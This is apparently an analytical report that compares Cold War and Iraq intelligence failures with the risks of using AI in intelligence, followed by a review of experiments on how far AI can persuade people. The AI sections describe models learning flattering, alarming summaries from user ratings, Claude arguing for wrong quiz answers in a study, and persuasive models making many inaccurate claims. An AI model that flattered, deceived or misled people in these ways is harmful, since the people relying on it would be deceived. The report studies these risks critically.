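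By 1986 the list had grown to 292 indicators, and the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of them to some degree. With a list that long, some signs will almost always appear by chance. If each had only a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a given fortnight for innocent reasons, and all were independent, observers would see about three per fortnight on average, and at least one in about 95 per cent of fortnights. In his commentary on the files, Fischer found no apparent ranking or weights for the indicators, and no stated number of them that would mean an attack was coming, so the part of RYAN that watched for imminent war lacked the precision of the 40,000-item model.

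Many signs also reflected how the Soviet bloc would itself prepare for war. The mass slaughter of cattle, for example, made sense for a government that expected a long mobilisation, but it had little to do with a surprise missile strike. KGB experts recognised part of this problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a discussion between Lev Shapkin of the KGB and the Stasi's foreign intelligence service, which Wolf headed. Shapkin pointed out that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so an attack could come without most of the measures on the list. He wanted to keep only signs that an attacker could not avoid giving, and he warned against being deceived by the number of other signs.

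### How the reports fed the fear

In June 1983, KGB headquarters told its London station that the American administration "is continuing its preparations for nuclear war", and the station then had to find evidence for a conclusion that headquarters had already reached. None of the political officers in London who worked on RYAN believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow's demand. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later explained that stations had to report alarming information even if they doubted it.

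The reports sent to Moscow left out these doubts. KGB field reports usually omitted specific sources, and RYAN reports usually lacked context too. In March 1984 the London station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The station had not used that format for more than three years. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. Readers in Moscow could easily have taken both messages for secret intelligence.

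Headquarters in Moscow gave officers praise for finding signs of an attack and new reasons to look for more. When an officer reported a local campaign for blood donors, because the instructions asked about blood drives, Moscow singled out the report as especially interesting. It also sent London an assessment describing a NATO plan for better communications in a crisis as a further sign of preparations for a surprise attack. The board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which leaders' worries led to more reports and the reports added to the worries.

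The blood-donor report shows why such evidence was almost worthless. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a country about to attack would hold a blood drive in 90 per cent of fortnights, and a country at peace in 60 per cent. Seeing a drive in a randomly chosen fortnight then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is weak evidence of war. But an officer who is required to find one, in a city where someone is always collecting blood, will report one whether or not war is coming. The ratio falls to 1, and Moscow learns nothing from the report about whether war is coming. To judge a report's value, Moscow needed to know how the officer came to send it, and it lacked that information.

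The best examples of this cycle are limited because they come largely from London, where Gordievsky worked. Several also date from early 1984, so they cannot explain how Soviet leaders behaved the previous autumn. But Shapkin's worry about being deceived suggests that KGB experts knew of a similar weakness without prompting from Gordievsky.

RYAN kept gaining staff as KGB officers lost faith in it. In July 1984 the KGB created a new division for the work and set aside 300 posts across the service. According to the board, the urgency was fading by then, and by early 1985 KGB officers no longer took the threat of surprise attack seriously. But monthly reports on signs of an attack continued until at least April 1989, when relations with the United States had changed completely.

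### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded Western Europe, and NATO answered first with limited nuclear strikes and then with an all-out attack. The 1983 exercise tested new procedures for sending nuclear orders and simulated raising NATO forces from normal readiness through every stage of alert.

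NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983 came at a bad moment. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the Pershing II missiles were about to arrive. Andropov, who had succeeded Leonid Brezhnev as Soviet leader a year earlier, was seriously ill. Soviet war plans also assumed that NATO might use a large exercise to hide the start of a real attack.

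The Soviet response was unusual. According to the board, Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Air force units suspended all flights except intelligence flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Gordievsky reported that on 8 or 9 November Moscow asked its stations in Western Europe about an alert at American bases, and mentioned preparations for a first strike as one possible explanation. Yet American intelligence did not see the large-scale mobilisation it would have expected before a Soviet attack on NATO.

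General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and did not have American forces raise their readiness in response. The board thought that American officers had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might really fear a first strike. If they had responded with an alert of their own, Moscow would have seen the sort of movement that it had listed as a sign of an attack.

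### How close was war?

The board concluded that the United States might have unknowingly put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), an American research group that fought for twelve years to have the study declassified, announced that the study revealed the war scare was real. However, the board itself found it hard to gauge how much the Able Archer exercise worried the Soviets, though it had little doubt that it did.

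Miles argues that the danger is a myth. He writes that most accounts of it go back to Gordievsky, and that no one has found the telegram Gordievsky described. Records in Eastern European archives show much less alarm. East German officers knew Able Archer's script in advance and noted that it did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting after Soviet forces shot down the airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic matters. Soviet generals also quickly accepted Stanislav Petrov's judgement in September that the satellite warning was false, which suggests they were not expecting an attack.

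Miles also relies on the timing of the alert, which he says ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the nuclear stage, when leaders who feared a hidden attack should have been most anxious. This is a strong point, but according to the board, most flying was suspended until 10 November.

The interviews in which former Soviet officials deny any fear are harder to assess. In 1991 Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the General Staff, said that nobody had thought war imminent. But the board had a 1984 report in which he used the word "imminent" and compared the situation to the weeks before the German invasion of 1941. Either the report was wrong or he had changed his story. The most important Russian archives remain closed, and only a few Politburo members took part in security discussions, so the silence of the full Politburo does not establish what Andropov and his closest colleagues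 believed.

Fischer, who had written the CIA study, later admitted that Gordievsky's account and the alarming tone of the KGB cables had "mesmerized" him and others. After reading the Stasi files, he concluded that both sides really feared war, even if the threat was not real. His conclusion seems right. There is only weak evidence that Moscow nearly launched a strike in November 1983, and much stronger evidence that its intelligence system encouraged false alarm for years.

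American analysts made the opposite mistake. In two estimates in 1984, they wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board objected more to the analysts' certainty than to their conclusion. It wanted them to weigh each possible explanation by its probability and by the harm of wrongly rejecting it. For example, suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that the Soviet fear was genuine and an 80 per cent chance that it was propaganda. If ignoring genuine fear would cause 100 units of harm and mistaking propaganda for fear would cause 5, the expected harm is 20 units from ignoring the fear and 4 from taking it seriously.

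The KGB reasoned in much the same way, since it thought that missing a real attack would be far worse than raising a false alarm. This reasoning is sensible when taking a threat seriously means toning down an exercise or telephoning the other side, but much more dangerous when it means raising an alert or striking first.

### What carries over to AI

RYAN's failures were the result of error rather than deliberate manipulation. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with the computer model, and a program of that kind had no aims of its own. But American agencies may have misled the KGB by accident. The FBI told the board that some double agents had passed on material about American military plans that could suggest preparations for a pre-emptive attack. An AI that collects intelligence would be vulnerable to the same problem, because information that one agency plants for its own purposes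 can end up as evidence in the enemy's threat estimate.

The lesson that applies most directly to AI is that headquarters' questions shaped the answers it received. An AI told to search millions of messages for signs of an attack will find some, as the London officers did. If its developers train it on users' ratings, analysts who mark alarming summaries as useful would teach it to produce more of them, much as Moscow encouraged alarming reports from London by praising the one about blood donors. This problem is related to chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. One remedy is to have the system search equally thoroughly for signs that no attack is coming, and report how many items it examined and rejected.

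A single score would also appeal to leaders now as much as it did to the engineers in the Politburo, and it would be just as easy to slant. If the KGB's model added up its weighted items, lowering every Soviet entry by 12 per cent would have taken the score from 45 to below 40. Nobody reading a monthly report could have spotted the change among 40,000 items, and smaller changes could add up to the same result over several years.

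Some of RYAN's weaknesses protected Soviet leaders, and an AI system would not have them. The KGB's London station often failed to send its fortnightly reports, and Moscow had to keep reminding it. Wolf thought the exercise a waste of time. The Stasi took years to compile its list of indicators. Software would check all 292 signs every hour, removing both the delays and the people who privately thought the task absurd. A language model could also explain to a doubtful leader why a full car park mattered and answer his objections, which RYAN's computers could not do.

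AI could improve on RYAN in other ways. It could attach the original source to every claim, so that a leader would know when one came from a newspaper, and it could detect when ten reports came from the same broadcast. It could also keep a record of its warnings and compare them with what happened. Soviet leaders did this only roughly, when the attack they had expected for more than two years did not come. Such a record would show whether a system raised too many false alarms, but it would contain no real nuclear first strike to learn from.

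## Iraq in 2002: how briefings and estimates misled leaders

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. All three judgements were wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden stocks of chemical weapons in 1991 and its biological weapons at about the same time, and that it had not tried to restart its nuclear programme.

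Intelligence on Iraq passed from collectors to analysts to the president's morning briefing, as it would in a nuclear crisis. Investigators also had far better access than historians of the KGB's Operation RYAN. Two inquiries traced the doubts as well as the errors: the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), and the *Case Study* (2005) by the commission President George W. Bush had appointed to study intelligence on weapons of mass destruction (the WMD Commission).

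The agencies set out their judgements in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint paper. Senators wanted it before they voted on war, so the agencies wrote it in under three weeks instead of the usual several months. The commission thought the rush had little effect on the conclusions.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy. Such tubes can serve as rocket casings or as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form that a bomb needs. United Nations sanctions barred Iraq from importing them for either purpose, so its secrecy about the purchase did little to show which one it intended.

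On 10 April 2001 the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, disagreed the next day. Its analysts pointed out that the tubes were half the diameter of the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and suggested they were meant for rockets or other conventional weapons. By 9 May they had found that Iraq had used tubes of the same diameter and wall thickness in an 81-millimetre rocket, and that inspectors had a record of them.

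The Energy Department was right, but its view had little influence. Over the next year the CIA wrote at least nine more assessments that added nothing to its argument. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not read them and object. The CIA also gained confidence because specialists at the army's National Ground Intelligence Center thought the tubes were unsuitable for rockets. The center's two main rocket analysts later said that they had not known the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket and had never received the Energy Department's reports.

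The CIA passed up chances to find its mistake. In September 2002 it rejected an officer's suggestion to get the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," a CIA analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee.

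George Tenet, the CIA director and the president's chief intelligence adviser, told the committee that he first heard of the dispute in September 2002, about seventeen months after it began. The committee concluded that until then he could only have given Bush the CIA's view. Yet the WMD Commission found that the CIA had told senior policymakers that agencies disagreed, while stressing that everyone thought the tubes *could* work in centrifuges. Perhaps papers mentioned the disagreement, but Tenet did not learn from them how serious it was.

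In the estimate, analysts from the Energy and State Departments explained at length why they thought the tubes were for rockets. But the summary used the phrase "most agencies believe", which conveyed near-unanimity that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and hid the fact that the agencies rejected each other's reasons. The CIA would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion, partly because of reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The other agencies gave those reports little weight.

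When Iraqi officials said that the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a "cover story" and counted it as support for the centrifuge theory. But Iraq would probably have said the same thing whether or not it was true, so the statement was almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio was near 1). When international inspectors returned to Iraq that November and agreed that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA suggested that Iraq was fooling them too.

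### Curveball

The claim that Iraq had biological weapons rested mainly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service, which journalists later identified as Germany's, that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories. The foreign service would not let the Americans question him, but it sent its notes to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's agency for collecting intelligence from human sources. Defense HUMINT distributed almost 100 reports based on his claims between January 2000 and September 2001. Its officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to decide whether he was telling the truth.

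The analysts' language became more certain as the reports accumulated. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested large-scale production, but that they could not confirm it. In the October 2002 estimate they wrote that Iraq "has" mobile facilities, and cited multiple sources. Besides Curveball, there were three sources, each with a single report, and Defense HUMINT had already declared one of them a fabricator. The estimate also called Curveball "credible". Analysts apparently meant only that his designs were technically plausible, but a policymaker would naturally have taken the word to mean that he was trustworthy.

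People who dealt with Curveball or checked his story had doubts from the start:

| When | Who doubted him, and why | How the doubt was lost |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American official met him and noticed a hangover and excellent English. His handlers had said he spoke none. | The official told CIA colleagues informally. Supervisors got an email about it on 4 February 2003. |
| 2001 | Two foreign services saw from images that a wall blocked the route he had described for the laboratories. | Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. |
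| April 2002 | Another foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. | The service also thought that much of his reporting was true, and officially continued to back it. |
| Autumn 2002 | An officer from the service handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch that he might be a fabricator. | The officer warned that his service would deny this. The division chief passed it on, but assumed that the CIA had other good sources. |
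| December 2002 | One of the division chief's subordinates argued that the CIA had not vetted him adequately. | An aide to the CIA's deputy director relied on an analyst who trusted him, and played down the doubts in a draft summary. |
| January 2003 | CIA officers abroad warned that nobody had been able to verify his information. | The deputy director remembers asking the analyst, who assured him that it was credible. |

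On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, used Curveball's claims in a speech to the United Nations Security Council. He had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from the speech, but nobody told him about the doubts over Curveball. The division chief says he warned Tenet by telephone the night before, which Tenet denies. The commission could not determine who had told whom, but it noticed that criticism of Curveball became milder when people wrote it down and as it moved up the CIA.

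Travel records later showed that Curveball had been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a weapons site. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004. It suspected that he had lied to win permanent asylum, and found no evidence that anyone had directed him. Unlike the honest error over the tubes, Curveball's story was a deliberate deception. Officials passed it on in good faith, and it helped cause a war, though he may have wanted only asylum.

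### Layering

The Senate committee used "layering" to mean basing a new assessment mainly on earlier judgements, with little new evidence. Analysts often have to do this, but it becomes misleading when they leave out the uncertainty of the earlier judgements, as they did when assessing Iraq's chemical weapons.

Satellite images showed a type of tanker truck that analysts associated with chemical or biological weapons. They judged from the trucks that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons around the country. They then judged from these suspected movements that Iraq had resumed production and had added much of its stockpile, which they put at up to 500 tonnes, within the past year. After the war, image analysts concluded that the activity had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

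Suppose each of these three inferences had a 70 per cent chance of being right if those before it were right. The chance that all three were right would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Someone who saw only the last inference would think the chance was 70 per cent. Iraq might still have had the weapons, but the trucks would be poor evidence for them.

Layering also spread errors from one subject to another. A senior analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had few chemical weapons. Curveball's reports about biological weapons changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding those was probably hiding chemical weapons too. Allied governments added to the false confidence by sharing reports without naming the sources, so several governments could rely on the same person and appear to confirm one another.

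### The president's daily brief

Bush also received the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the CIA prepared each morning. The White House refused to show the relevant briefs to the Senate committee, but the commission saw a limited selection. It found the same faults as in the estimate, but "magnified". Articles used information from a known fabricator, attributed claims to multiple sources when nearly everything came from one, and sometimes had headlines more alarming than the text.

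The format of the briefings made them more misleading. A short article has little room to explain doubts, and several articles in a row look like fresh confirmation even if they all depend on one source. When an official asked a question, the answer often went out as another article, so one person's interest could make a subject seem more important to everyone else. The WMD Commission told Bush in a letter that the briefings had "overstated the case" that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes.

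The White House later used this criticism in its own defence. In a statement of November 2005, reproduced by the American Presidency Project (2005), it answered the suggestion that Bush had seen better intelligence than Congress by quoting the commission's finding that the briefs were "more alarmist" and "less nuanced" than the estimate. If the commission was right, the person with the most power to start the war was reading a less careful version of the evidence than the estimate contained. The estimate was also poorly presented, since it ran to 90 pages and the agencies' admission that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the 1991 Gulf War came only on page 13.

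### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

American agencies had made a similar mistake about a nuclear rival. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. In 1958 the agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by about 1961 or 1962. In February 1960 they forecast 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, they cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union had about four intercontinental missiles in service, and the United States had several dozen.

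The services that helped write these estimates had money at stake. The air force wanted more bombers and missiles, and its analysts usually gave the highest Soviet numbers. The army and navy competed with it for funds and gave lower ones. There was so little evidence that each service could honestly choose the assumptions that suited it. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, but he could not explain why in public without revealing spy flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and as president he expanded the missile force even after it had disappeared.

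Photographs corrected the missile estimate within months because analysts accepted that missiles absent from the pictures did not exist. Inspectors in Iraq also found nothing, but analysts believed that Iraq was deceiving them, so they took an empty site as a sign of successful hiding.

### Did leaders get what they asked for?

Both inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements on Iraq's weapons. The timing supports this finding, because the errors came before serious planning for the war. Curveball's reports had raised the estimate of the biological threat in 2000, before Bush took office, and the CIA settled on its view of the tubes five months before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

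But this evidence came largely from the analysts themselves, who might not have noticed how much the mood around them affected their work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) treated the abrupt change in the 2002 estimate as a sign, but not proof, of undue influence. An Energy Department analyst admitted that his department had not wanted to deny, just before a war, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Other analysts assumed the worst because American troops might soon face any weapons Iraq had. Assuming the worst was a good reason to give the troops protective suits but a poor basis for deciding to invade, and the estimate did not indicate whether its judgements were worst-case assumptions.

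The commission also had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence, according to a passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel* includes a statement by Senator Jay Rockefeller announcing later findings by the Senate committee. He accused the administration of presenting intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent". Pentagon policy staff briefed White House offices on Iraq's supposed links to terrorists. A former State Department official told Arms Control Today that the staff's conclusions were more alarmist than those of the intelligence agencies, but he did not know how much those conclusions had influenced anyone.

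The agencies misled leaders about Iraq's weapons, and leaders then misled the public about how certain the evidence was. Leaders had less excuse for overstating the certainty than for being wrong about the weapons, at least after October 2002, when they could read the dissent over the aluminum tubes in the intelligence estimate.

### What an AI that summarises reports would change

An AI that summarises intelligence could repeat the layering in hours instead of years. It might drop a "probably" when it shortens a report, then use its own summary as a source for the next one. Human editors dropped similar qualifiers in 2002, when they removed phrases such as "we assess" from the estimate's main judgements while matching them to a public version. The AI could also answer every official's question with another fluent page, and the volume could make thin evidence look solid, as it did then. If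 all the agencies used the same model, they might lose the independent judgement that let the Energy Department get the tubes right.

AI could reduce other faults. Defense HUMINT declared one source a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, which ended up in the estimate and in Powell's speech. Software could find every paper that relied on such a report and warn the paper's readers. The documents behind the Niger story, which reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002, were crude forgeries. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. A program could have caught the wrong date in seconds if someone had given it the documents. The CIA did not examine them properly for months, and in the meantime Bush told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

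Curveball would have been harder to catch. CIA analysts believed him because his reports were detailed and technically sound, and an AI reading the same reports would have had the same reasons to believe him. Some of the earliest doubts came from an official who had met him in person.

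## Experiments on how far AI can change people's minds

CIA analysts believed the Iraqi defector known as Curveball partly because his reports contained so much technical detail. AI chatbots seem to persuade people in a similar way, by making many specific claims that listeners rarely check. Since late 2024, researchers have measured how well this works in experiments with more than 100,000 people. Nearly all were members of the public paid a small amount to answer surveys, so the results may not apply to a president or a general.

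Most of the experiments follow the same plan. Researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then assign each person at random either to a conversation with an AI that argues for the statement (the treatment) or to a control group that never hears the argument. Afterwards they ask everyone again. The effect of the AI is

effect = mean attitude after treatment − mean attitude in the control group.

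If the people who talked to the AI average 60 afterwards and the control group averages 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. That could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a quarter of them moved by 40 and the rest didn't move. The figure includes honest persuasion as well as manipulation. The researchers told the AI what to argue for, so the results show how persuasive AI can be, but not whether an AI would ever mislead someone unprompted.

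### The large studies of 2025

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They had 19 language models argue for 707 political positions, on subjects from housing to national security, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's views by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8 points. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

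A single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, about two-thirds as far as a conversation with the same model. Leaders are more likely to read a page that an AI helped to write than to debate with a chatbot, so the smaller figure may be more relevant. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions with personal information about the listener would move people by 15.9 points on average, and would move those who disagreed at the start by about 26 points.

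People's opinions of famous politicians changed much less. Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the work, reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points and that about a third of this rise lasted a month. The effect was larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, according to Scientific American. In Massachusetts, where the chatbot discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, it exceeded 10 points. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump and Harris but had given little thought to psychedelics. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so warning people does not fully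 protect them.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested deception directly. They paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a partner argued by text for one of two answers. The partner was either Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for being persuasive. For each question, they randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

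People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of the answers right. Claude raised this to 82 per cent when it argued for the right answers and cut it to 55 per cent when it argued for the wrong ones. Human persuaders changed scores less in both directions, to 78 and 62 per cent. A second model, DeepSeek v3, outperformed the humans only when it argued for wrong answers, and that comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

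Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. The decline came mainly from its attempts to deceive. After quiz takers had held firmly to a correct answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its later advice 61 per cent of the time, down from 73 per cent. Human persuaders lost almost no influence after similar failures. People evidently learned to distrust Claude when they caught it deceiving them, which they could do only because they already knew some of the answers. A president who reads that enemy missile brigades have left their bases usually has no such knowledge to check the claim against.

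### Newer models against expert persuaders

At the end of 2025 it was still unclear whether AI was generally better at persuasion than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the available comparisons and found a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Results varied with the model, the topic and the design of the conversation, and there were few studies to pool.

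Newer models did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and compared some of them with real campaign advertisements. It measured the share of people who supported a policy, so its figures can't be compared directly with shifts on a 100-point scale. In August 2025 the chatbots raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. When they argued against a higher minimum wage, they gained 14 points, compared with about 6 for an advertisement from an earlier experiment. The comparison was somewhat unequal, because the videos lasted a minute at most and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words. None of the chatbots refused to argue its assigned side.

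A harder test came from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they matched 6,923 people with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their strongest opponents were 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours of paid time researching them and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved people by about 13 points, more than any group of humans:

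| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

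A leader in a crisis often has to choose for or against something, so it also matters how many people changed sides. Among those who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. The AI also persuaded people to give away small amounts of money. Participants who could donate any part of a £1 bonus gave 21 pence more to Save the Children after talking to Claude than after a neutral conversation, while professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence.

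Most of the effect wore off within months. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers questioned 2,782 people again about the political issues. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. One conversation would therefore do little to slant a leader's beliefs for years, but the effect would have much less time to fade in a crisis that lasts a week.

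### What makes AI persuasive

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than anything else the researchers measured. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

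It is less clear why more claims work better. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, or that a long list is more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener. People may also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. The last explanation would be the most worrying for intelligence work, because officials in 2002 were already inclined to treat many reports from one source as confirmation.

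Instructions affect how many facts a model uses. In the 2025 experiments, models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some methods recommended by psychologists, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. But the fact-based instruction may not help every model. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found that it made Claude slightly more persuasive and GPT-4.1 much less persuasive.

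Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text, can matter more than size. The two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, while a tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training predicted a gain of only 1.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used 56,283 conversations to train a second AI to predict which of a chatbot's replies would do most to change a listener's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the second AI picked one to send. This added only about 0.6 points to the persuasive effect of commercial models, but it raised that of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with the August version of GPT-4o. Someone who wanted to tamper with an official's AI assistant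 would therefore not need the resources of a leading AI company to make it persuasive.

Giving the AI personal details, such as the listener's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, made it only about 0.4 points more persuasive, much less than many people had feared. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But in both studies the AI was addressing strangers. An assistant with years of a minister's questions and drafts would know far more about the minister's worries, and these experiments can't show how much that would help.

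Confident language is a weaker explanation for AI's persuasiveness than it first seemed. Liu and colleagues linked part of Claude's success to words such as "completely" and "totally", but in the 2026 experiments the AI used fewer such words than its human opponents and was still more persuasive.

### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive AI was often the least accurate. In the 2025 experiments, checkers rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate overall. But when the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average combination made about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

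The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones. A developer who trains an AI adviser to be convincing could therefore make it more misleading by mistake, without any tampering or misalignment.

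The trade-off may not be inevitable. In 2026 accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. But the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Unlike the participants, officials have staff who can check facts, but checking takes time. If an AI made 37 claims and an aide needed two minutes for each, checking them all would take 74 minutes. Claims based on secret intelligence would take longer, because the aide might have to find the original report and someone with permission to discuss it.

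### Framing and support for nuclear strikes

None of these chatbots argued for using nuclear weapons. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic and colleagues, 2026, Texas National Security Review) describes survey experiments without AI that tested how the presentation of a nuclear decision affects people's choices. The 2,957 participants, all American adults, read a mock news story about a ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win. They could continue the war or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. In nearly all versions, the strike would prevent any further American deaths.

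The researchers varied how many American troops would die if the war went on. When the story gave no figure, 14 per cent of people preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When it predicted 40,000 American deaths, 50 per cent did. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million civilians rose from 15 to 36 per cent. Even when the forecast was 100 American deaths, more than a fifth of people chose a nuclear strike. A higher forecast gives people a reason to reconsider as well as changing how the choice is presented. But a leader would depend on others for the forecast, so an AI that overstated expected losses could make a strike look more acceptable without recommending one.

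The list of options mattered too. At first each person saw only one possible strike, either the smaller or the larger. Later the researchers offered everyone the same three choices: the ground war, the strike that would kill 100,000 people and the one that would kill 2 million.

| Strike that people saw first | Support for a nuclear strike at first | Support for either strike later |
|---|---|---|
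| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

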